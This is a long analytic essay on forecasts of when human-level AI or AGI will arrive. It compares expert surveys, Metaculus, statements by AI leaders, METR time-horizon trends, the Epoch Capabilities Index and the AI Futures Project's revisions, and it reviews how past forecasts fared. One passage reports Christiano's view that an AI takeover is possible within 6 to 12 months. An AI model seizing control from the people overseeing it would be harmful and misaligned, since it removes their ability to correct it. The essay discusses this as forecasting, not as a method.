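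The assumption about disruption can't explain much of a 69-year gap unless researchers thought a collapse of science very likely. The specific jobs seem a better explanation. It is easy to suppose that progress will eventually cover something as abstract as "every task", whereas thinking about a surgeon brings particular difficulties to mind. But that doesn't make the later date more accurate. When respondents named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing and mathematics, where AI has since had some of its greatest successes.

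Even the form of the HLMI question changed the answer. The survey asked half of the respondents when the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and their answers put a 50% chance 17 years away. It asked the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 50 years, and their answers put a 50% chance 34 years away. Nobody knows which form gives better forecasts, so the organisers weighted them equally, combining results of roughly 2040 and 2057 into the 2047 forecast.

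Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pools the answers about tasks and jobs. The pooled forecast gives a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He advises against quoting only a median, which would hide this 55-year spread.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The new dates are 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for all occupations, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The gap between the two dates shrank from 104 years in the 2022 survey to 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024, but the organisers still can't fully explain it.

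The forecast date for HLMI was about 2060 in both the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and nearly all of its shift to the 2040s came after ChatGPT launched in late 2022. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) had already found a median of 2040 to 2050 in an earlier poll, but for the easier milestone of machines that could do most human professions about as well as a typical person.

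### The LEAP panel and Metaculus

LEAP asked its members about AGI between April 20 and May 11, 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Their median answer was 80%. They then gave a year, assuming that this does happen. The median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Lee and others report the 2050 median without mentioning that assumption.

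Multiplying the two answers gives a rough overall forecast of a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The experts' forecast therefore reaches 50% between 2050 and 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

These dates are surprisingly late, because the AI researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey put HLMI at 2042, and HLMI is in most ways harder than LEAP's AGI. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks and permits five times the cost. One reason for the later dates may be that HLMI only has to be possible to build, while LEAP's AGI has to be on sale and convince a majority of the panel. LEAP also includes economists and policy researchers, who may expect more obstacles than people who build AI systems.

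The experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter about as much as electricity, and another 35% chance that it will matter more, on the scale of agriculture or even the rise of humans. The superforecasters' figures were nearly the same. Both groups had raised their ratings slightly since the summer of 2025. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

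Metaculus forecasters expect their milestones much sooner. In June 2026, the median forecast for weakly general AI, from about 1,700 participants, was June 2028, with a range from November 2026 to March 2032. An earlier median had been January 2026, which had already passed. For the harder question, Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* recorded a median of September 2032 on March 15, 2026. It had been April 2033 less than three weeks before. Forecasters can revise their answers at any time, so the medians respond quickly to news, but both the June and March medians were recorded before the major results of the autumn.

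### What well-known researchers expected in late 2026

*'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives one of the more careful versions of this view in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Using the AI Futures Project's milestones, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". If nobody slows development down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028.

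Mowshowitz's main reason is that progress sped up in 2026, when many forecasters had expected it to slow. He thinks the companies' own accounts of how much AI was helping them should have persuaded people months earlier. He says people still contribute mainly "research taste", the ability to pick ideas worth trying. Once AI has that too, he expects a SAR to lead quickly to a TED-AI. But he adds that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can move the date a lot, and that it is a bad idea to rely on a plan that works only if everything happens in 2027. Members of the AI Futures Project go a little further and expect a SAR in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

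Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, gave a series of talks in November. Mowshowitz reports that he expects very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. This forecast is about who has control, which is a separate question from whether AI can match people at every task. AI might take over before any robot could wire a house, or people might stay in charge of AI that was better than them at all desk work. "Losing control" is also ambiguous, since some people use it to mean extinction and others a gradual loss of influence.

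Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away (2028 or 2029). Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) gives his earlier estimates as five to ten years in December 2025 and around 2030 in May 2026. It attributes part of his growing confidence to progress with agents, which can use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. In April he had said that AI still lacked the ability to keep learning from new experience, and needed better memory and more consistent reasoning. Of these, memory may depend partly on the harness, as it did for Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

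Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), he has proposed an "Einstein Test" in which developers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The test requires forming a new explanation, the hardest grade of induction, and nearly every human would fail it. A system could meet LEAP's definition of AGI and put many professionals out of work without coming close to passing.

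Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in January 2025 that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, or by early 2028. The word "almost" makes this a lower bar than HLMI, and the phrase doesn't specify whether physical tasks count. In September 2026 Amodei called for companies to slow development. If they did so for long enough, his date could prove too early even if he was right about the technology.

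### Those who expect it later or doubt the method

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) cites this result and Chollet's remark that the industry's focus on language models had delayed AGI by five to ten years. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that AI needs to learn how the physical world works and that training on text isn't enough. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for combining neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away.

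These positions date from before the results of 2026. Chollet made his remark in 2024, and language models have since solved the games he helped to design. Most of the statements also concern methods rather than dates. The systems that did best on ARC-AGI and in mathematics often combined a language model with something else, such as a program that tests its guesses or a proof checker. It's fair to say that scaling alone wasn't enough, but that isn't a reason to expect AGI late, since developers could add the missing parts.

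A small survey from October 2026 suggests that researchers separate the question of when AGI will arrive from whether it needs a breakthrough. Cybernews polled 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI, defining AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, another 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% in three to five. Yet 52.4% thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. These four shares add up to 118.4%, so at least 18% of respondents must have believed both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it exists already or will within five years.

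The difference between the 76% of early 2025 and the 52.4% of late 2026 is weak evidence that doubters are changing their minds, because the questions weren't the same and 103 people is a small sample. LEAP is better evidence because it asked the same people the same question nine months apart, and most of them barely changed their answers. Hassabis's estimate, by contrast, changed by years within ten months.

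### The spread of forecasts

The table runs roughly from the latest dates to the earliest.

| Who | When they answered | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | Full automation of labour | 50% by 2116 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | All occupations | 50% by 2098 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if it happens |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI | 80% before 2100; median 2047 if it happens |
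| AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | HLMI | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | HLMI | 50% by 2042 |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | AGI | About 2035 |
| Metaculus | March 2026 | General AI | Median September 2032 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | All human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus | June 2026 | Weakly general AI | Median June 2028 |
| Amodei | January 2025 | Better than almost all humans at almost all tasks | 2027 to early 2028 |
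| Legg | November 2026 | AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | Possible within 6 to 12 months |

The early dates tend to be for narrower milestones and to come from people who answered recently and who work on AI or follow it closely. Because these factors occur together, the table can't show how much each one matters.

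Forecasts of human-level AI depend partly on who answers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of volunteers, many of them junior AI professionals worried about its risks. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, twelve years before the date from AI Impacts' December 2024 survey. People who think AGI is near are more likely to volunteer forecasts, and perhaps to go into AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may contain too many optimists for that reason.

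AI Impacts invites everyone who published at its chosen venues instead of asking for volunteers, but only about 10% of the 19,874 invitations to its 2024 survey led to a response. Korzekwa and the other organisers checked who had taken part in the 2023 survey and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. This suggests that factors such as where people work didn't skew the sample much, but people with strong views about AGI may still have been more likely to answer. A bias in the other direction comes from the leading companies publishing less than they used to. Their researchers, who see the newest models first, are probably under-represented as a result.

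Company leaders have an interest in predicting early dates, which help them attract money and staff. Hassabis has acknowledged that he used some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. But company leaders have also seen models that outsiders haven't, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* gives their views some weight for that reason. It guesses that progress will be slower than they expect, but maybe only by a few years. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found them only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months. Commercial interest doesn't explain the views of Christiano or Mowshowitz, who both want more time before anyone builds superintelligence. However, people who want a slowdown have their own reason to stress early dates.

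Surveys also go out of date. AI Impacts' newest figures were 21 months old when they appeared, and its respondents had seen none of the ARC-AGI-3 games or the proofs of 2026. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave AI an even chance of solving a problem like the Riemann hypothesis within 27 years, and it took three. LEAP's delay was much shorter but still mattered. Its experts predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR, a research group that measures this, published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model. Nine days after it closed, OpenAI announced that a model had settled Erdős's conjecture about distances.

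News reports can lengthen the delay. In an October 2026 article, Voss reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading member of the AI Futures Project, expected AGI in 2034. That was his estimate from January, and by November he expected an intelligence explosion in 2027.

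## Forecasts built on trends in capability

Kokotajlo and the rest of the AI Futures Project revised their dates several times in 2026 because they extrapolate measured trends, and new measurements kept arriving. They began with METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Other forecasters use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Both measures have risen steadily for years, but to get a date for human-level AI from either one, forecasters have to guess how high it must go.

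### How METR measures a time horizon

To find out how long its tasks take people, METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of them as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The first version, by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), combined two sets of longer technical tasks with 66 new ones that take people 30 seconds or less. METR then gives each task to an AI model six times and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

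The curve is logistic, so halving the length of a task always multiplies the odds of success by the same number. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 14 hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1 and an 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1, so making the tasks 14 times shorter multiplied the odds by 4, or by about 1.4 for each halving. If the curve kept that shape for even shorter tasks, the model would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about 8 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because it would need many more very short tasks, and the true figure could be quite different. But with a curve this flat, the horizon depends heavily on how much reliability the forecaster requires.

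A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works, since agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

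### Doubling times and the end of the scale

| Published | Models covered | Doubling time of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | About 7 months |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days |
| November 2026 | Recent models | About 3.6 months |

Some of the apparent acceleration came from a change of tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old collection and 89 days on the new one. The change lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. Still, both collections show faster growth after 2024 than before.

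A bigger problem is that METR began to run out of tasks the models couldn't do, and it needs some failures to estimate a model's limit. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Journalist Timothy Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. His figure is lower than Todd's, probably because METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, which lowered its estimates of recent horizons by up to 20%. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026) puts the model's 80% horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which is still within the range METR could measure.

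METR extended the scale on November 20 with much longer tasks. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), so the trend had continued well past the old ceiling. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January figures, had guessed that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, on the grounds that the extra speed came from rapidly increasing the computing spent on reinforcement learning and that companies couldn't keep up that rate of increase for long. By November, the 50% horizon showed no sign of this slowdown.

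### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before models score close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining 37 benchmarks. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together, so it can compare two models even if they were tested on different benchmarks. The scores have no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning fixed scores to certain models, such as 130 for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

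Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Among models METR has measured, each doubling of the 80% horizon corresponds to about five ECI points. At that rate, 14 points a year would double the horizon every 4.3 months, and 16.4 points every 3.7 months, close to METR's own trend.

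The conversion is much less reliable for a single model. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months, but outsiders estimated that it was roughly on trend on Epoch's version. Todd used Anthropic's index to predict that Mythos would have an 80% horizon of about 6 hours, but the measured figure was about half that. An error of one doubling moves a forecast by only about four months, but it matters when someone uses the ECI to estimate the horizon of a model that METR hasn't tested.

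### How far the date moves

Anyone can turn the trend into a date with one formula:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / present horizon)

Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of one hour in February 2026. If replacing human programmers requires an 80% horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon must double 11 times. At four months per doubling, it would reach that length in October 2029.

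| Doubling time | One working year required | Three working years required |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | October 2029 | April 2030 |
| 5.5 months | February 2031 | November 2031 |
| 7 months | July 2032 | June 2033 |

The forecast date depends far more on the doubling time than on the required horizon. Nobody knows what horizon would be enough, so it is reassuring in one way that tripling the requirement adds only 1.6 doublings, which take 6 months at the fastest rate in the table and 11 at the slowest. The date also depends on the starting point. Replacing Opus 4.6 with Mythos, released two months later, moves the earliest date in the table from October 2029 to May 2029. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months at the four-month rate.

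All of these dates assume a constant doubling time. Many forecasters expect it to shrink, since an AI that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks may need to learn little more to do so over several months. One of Todd's readers objected that junior developers who can finish tasks lasting weeks don't automatically know how to direct a very large project for years. METR's original data fitted a constant doubling time much better than a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time, but those data only covered horizons of up to about an hour.

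### The AI Futures Model and its revisions

The AI Futures Project published a more elaborate model in December 2025. It projects effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in software, and estimates how much of it an Automated Coder (AC) would need. In the simulation, software improves faster as AI takes over more coding and gets better at choosing experiments, which speeds up the growth of effective compute. Each author gives a range for every uncertain quantity, and the model is run thousands of times with values drawn from those ranges to produce a spread of dates.

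The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reported the first results, which put fully autonomous coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. That was about three years later than in the group's *AI 2027* scenario. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder (AC) was late 2029, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was early 2032.

By April, both had moved their medians about a year and a half earlier, to mid-2028 and mid-2030. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the change to METR's new task collection and to results for three new models. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also reduced the 80% horizon he thought AC required from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the simple table above, those two changes alone move the date from November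 2031 to October 2029. Part of the revision therefore came from his judgement of what the milestone requires, not from a measurement. Kokotajlo's actual median was earlier than either date because the forecasting model allows progress to speed up.

In August, the group added methods that didn't depend on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which horizon corresponded to AC, or whether any finite one did. They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 at AC, and a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus 1. Growing from 1 to 19 would take that quantity 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which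 gives May 2028 for AC.

The estimate of present uplift is the weakest part of the forecast. A METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 would move the forecast date to May 2029. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested an uplift of 4 and a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would move it to May 2027, but the staff probably overestimated how much AI was helping them.

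A third method extrapolated AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates, and the final medians for AC became slightly earlier. Kokotajlo's was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030, assuming development goes as fast as technically feasible. Lifland's range was still wide, with a 10% chance by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070.

The largest change came on November 10. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. He had also put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arriving before 2029 at only 50%. All the authors now thought a SAR would probably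 arrive in 2027, and gave Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

They used six methods:

| What they extrapolated | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste, improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
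| The extra uplift that comes with each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| A simple feedback model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The first four methods don't account for AI speeding up progress any further. The fifth assumes that better software alone can sustain an intelligence explosion, which is one of the main points in dispute.

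The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's study of it. If METR overestimated the speed-up, several of them would be wrong in the same direction. The February date is particularly unreliable. To get it, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated runs that matched the new estimate, to which the model had assigned a very low probability. If the model got the speed-up wrong because of a flaw in its structure, selecting its most extreme runs doesn't correct the flaw. When they also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date became later. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and said they hadn't reached firm conclusions about why the model had failed.

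### Benchmark tasks and real work

Later that month, the writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that such forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in an actual research organisation. By his reading of company data, AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks that take people about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He calculated that horizons estimated from the ECI were 41 and 33 times as long, which implies roughly six and nine hours.

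OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives more detailed figures. Between March and October, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In a breakdown by task, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

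One can draw a curve like METR's through each month's two success rates by treating the tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

| Horizon implied by OpenAI's figures | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. But the October figure matches Naam's, which he had raised to allow for faulty tools and for requests that were ambiguous or impossible. The table also supports his claim that the 80% horizon at OpenAI has grown much more slowly than METR's trend. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on the benchmark. If both rates continued, the 50% horizon would reach a working year in about four years and the 80% horizon in about twenty. Neither forecast is reliable,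 but they show that the same data can support very different forecasts.

Part of the gap comes from how people time the tasks. METR's contractors have never seen the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. An OpenAI researcher who asks for help with familiar code would do the same work much faster. Naam accepts that this could account for a factor of up to ten. If it did, the remaining gaps would be factors of about three and four.

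OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September with the same main title, explains that an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and that the task's length was an estimate of how long a person would have taken, not a measured time. Errors in those estimates would tend to make the 80% horizon too short, because some long tasks that the agent failed would be counted as short ones. Because the curve is so flat, even a few such failures shorten the horizon a lot.

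The choice of tasks could also bias the result in either direction. Researchers may assign harder work as agents improve, so a rising success rate could understate progress. They may also withhold tasks they expect an agent to fail, which would make it look more capable than it is. The figures for agents working alone leave out what they achieve with help. According to the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months needed at least one human intervention.

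Critics objected to METR's tasks long before Naam had company data. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that a computer can score all of them automatically, that none involves working with other agents, and that few carry a severe penalty for mistakes. METR had acknowledged all of this and had scored its longer tasks for "messiness" out of 16. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that the average was 3.2 and that none scored above 8. METR put writing a good research paper between 9 and 15. METR has also found that AI does substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

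Naam seems right that a benchmark horizon of a week doesn't mean AI can do a week of a researcher's ordinary work. It's less clear how much this should delay a forecast. A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so if AI improved as fast at real work as on the benchmark, real work would lag by a year and a half. An agent with a short 80% horizon can also still be useful, because checking a failed attempt often takes less work than doing the job by hand. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff how much of their team's headcount they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents, and the median answer was 40%. To reach AC, they would have to be willing to give up every human software engineer.

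The objection also applies more to the April forecast, which used time horizons directly, than to the November forecast, which relied mainly on the estimated pace of progress at Anthropic. The pace at other companies may differ. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of the company's AI research as a whole in October, although AI was automating some parts of it.

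The November forecast depends on AI's research taste continuing to improve, and METR tested a similar ability when it extended its scale. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) included tasks with no automatic score. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, which METR's researchers judged. The researchers considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

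## How earlier forecasts fared

People have published forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive since at least the early 1960s, and some of the best-known forecasters worked on the theory of induction. The first forecasts were much too early, but in the last two years most errors have been predictions that were too late.

### Dates from Good, Solomonoff, Vinge and Legg

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with the potential of a human baby would then cost many times more, and one with the potential of a baby Newton only slightly more than that. People could educate this last machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a better one. His guess,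 "for what it is worth", was that this would happen in 1978.

That date proved wrong, as did Good's later claim that an ultraintelligent machine would probably exist before the end of the twentieth century. But Good also described what might happen if he was wrong, and his description fits the language models of 2023 quite well. He said people might have to settle for machines with an immense memory but only a little intelligence, which would translate languages and write music and poetry very fast, mostly without inspiration.

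In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) listed six future milestones and estimated the time between them. The essay's transcriber calculated the calendar ranges in the table, counting "a few years" as ten.

| Milestone | Solomonoff's timing | Calendar range | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years, with 2 to 25 much more likely | 1986–2035 | Open |
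| A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | 5 to 10 years after the theory | 1991–2045 | Arguably reached |
| A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it reads | 5 to 10 years after the theory | 1991–2045 | Largely reached |
| Problem solving near a human's in fields such as mathematics and science | A few years later | 2001–2055 | Reached in mathematics, disputed elsewhere |
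| The capacity of the whole computer science community | About 10 years later | 2011–2065 | Open |
| Many times that capacity | About 11 years later | 2022–2076 | Open |

None of these ranges has turned out wrong, but each spans about fifty years, which makes an error unlikely. Solomonoff's narrower estimate now looks impressive. It put the general theory before 2010, machines that read English by about 2020, and human-level problem solving a few years after that. But he got the order wrong, because developers reached the next milestones without a general theory, which he had thought was the critical bottleneck.

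The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge gave a narrower range in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named years because a critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising it within thirty years. The year 2030 has not yet passed, but the bolder forecast in his abstract, that the technological means would exist within thirty years, or by 2023, was too early by most definitions.

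Shane Legg's forecast has gone unchanged the longest. Al Fin (2009) reported in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* that Legg expected human-level AI around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range from 2018 to 2036. At the end of 2011 Legg kept that forecast and added that he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple new problems. No well-known system combined all of these by the end of 2019, so his short-range forecast did worse than his long-range one has so far.

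The milestone may have become easier since 2009. In an interview covered by The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg applied the date to minimal AGI, an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expected full AGI, which could also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. But "human-level" could easily have meant the level of a typical human in 2009 too.

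### Always twenty years away

Four famous forecasters can't show how well people predict AI in general. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions going back to the 1950s, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. If the predictor gave a range, he took its midpoint, and if a source reported several experts, he took the median. If a predictor gave a date only for weaker or superhuman AI, he used that date unchanged.

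Armstrong and Sotala's data didn't support the popular theory that predictors expect AI to arrive around the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

The 95 predictions gave more support to the joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, which is close enough to seem important but too far off for anyone to hold the predictor to it soon. Of these predictions, 34 (36%) were for AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

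The study's most striking conclusion, that experts did no better than laypeople, was a mistake. It rested on the two groups' predictions looking almost identical. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to an error in how the spreadsheet was built and read. Sotala (2016), in a post of the same title, confirmed that the flawed result came from a misunderstanding about the meaning of the data he had coded. The clustering finding is unaffected, because it doesn't depend on who counted as an expert. But the study gives no good evidence about whether experts predict AI better than other people.

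Armstrong and Sotala also had a reason to distrust experts here that doesn't depend on the spreadsheet. People become good at judgements they make repeatedly and get quick feedback on, and nobody predicting the first human-level AI has had any feedback.

A collection of published predictions also over-represents people who want to publish one. A 1970s survey by the British AI researcher Donald Michie covered about ten times as many people as are known to have made public predictions before 1980. It suggests that most computer scientists of the time did not expect human-level AI by 2014, so the field was probably less over-optimistic than its most quoted members. Armstrong and Sotala's database seems to count the whole survey as one prediction.

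The wait that surveys predict has also shortened rather than staying at twenty years. According to Portfolio, the expected wait for HLMI fell by 27 years between AI Impacts' 2016 and 2024 surveys, more than the eight years that passed. The older poll by Müller and Bostrom also can't yet be judged. Its four groups of respondents gave median dates between 2020 and 2024 for a 10% chance of machines that could do most human professions. Those years have passed without such machines, as the respondents thought most likely.

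### Why recent forecasts were too slow

AI Impacts' 2016 survey also asked about 32 narrower milestones. Six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found that the forecasts as a whole seemed about right. But the blog Planned Obsolescence concluded that progress in language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023, and forecast errors have been larger since then.

In October 2026, Todd compared his own and several other groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated that progress most, and AI experts somewhat less.

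| What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours at the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
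| AI solves a long-standing problem in mathematics | Median AI researcher in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: small by now | Small |

Todd's FrontierMath forecast was more optimistic than most, but he still didn't expect a score in the nineties until 2030. He gives two main reasons why his forecasts of progress were too slow. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he didn't know whether that would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged the shape of the curve. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

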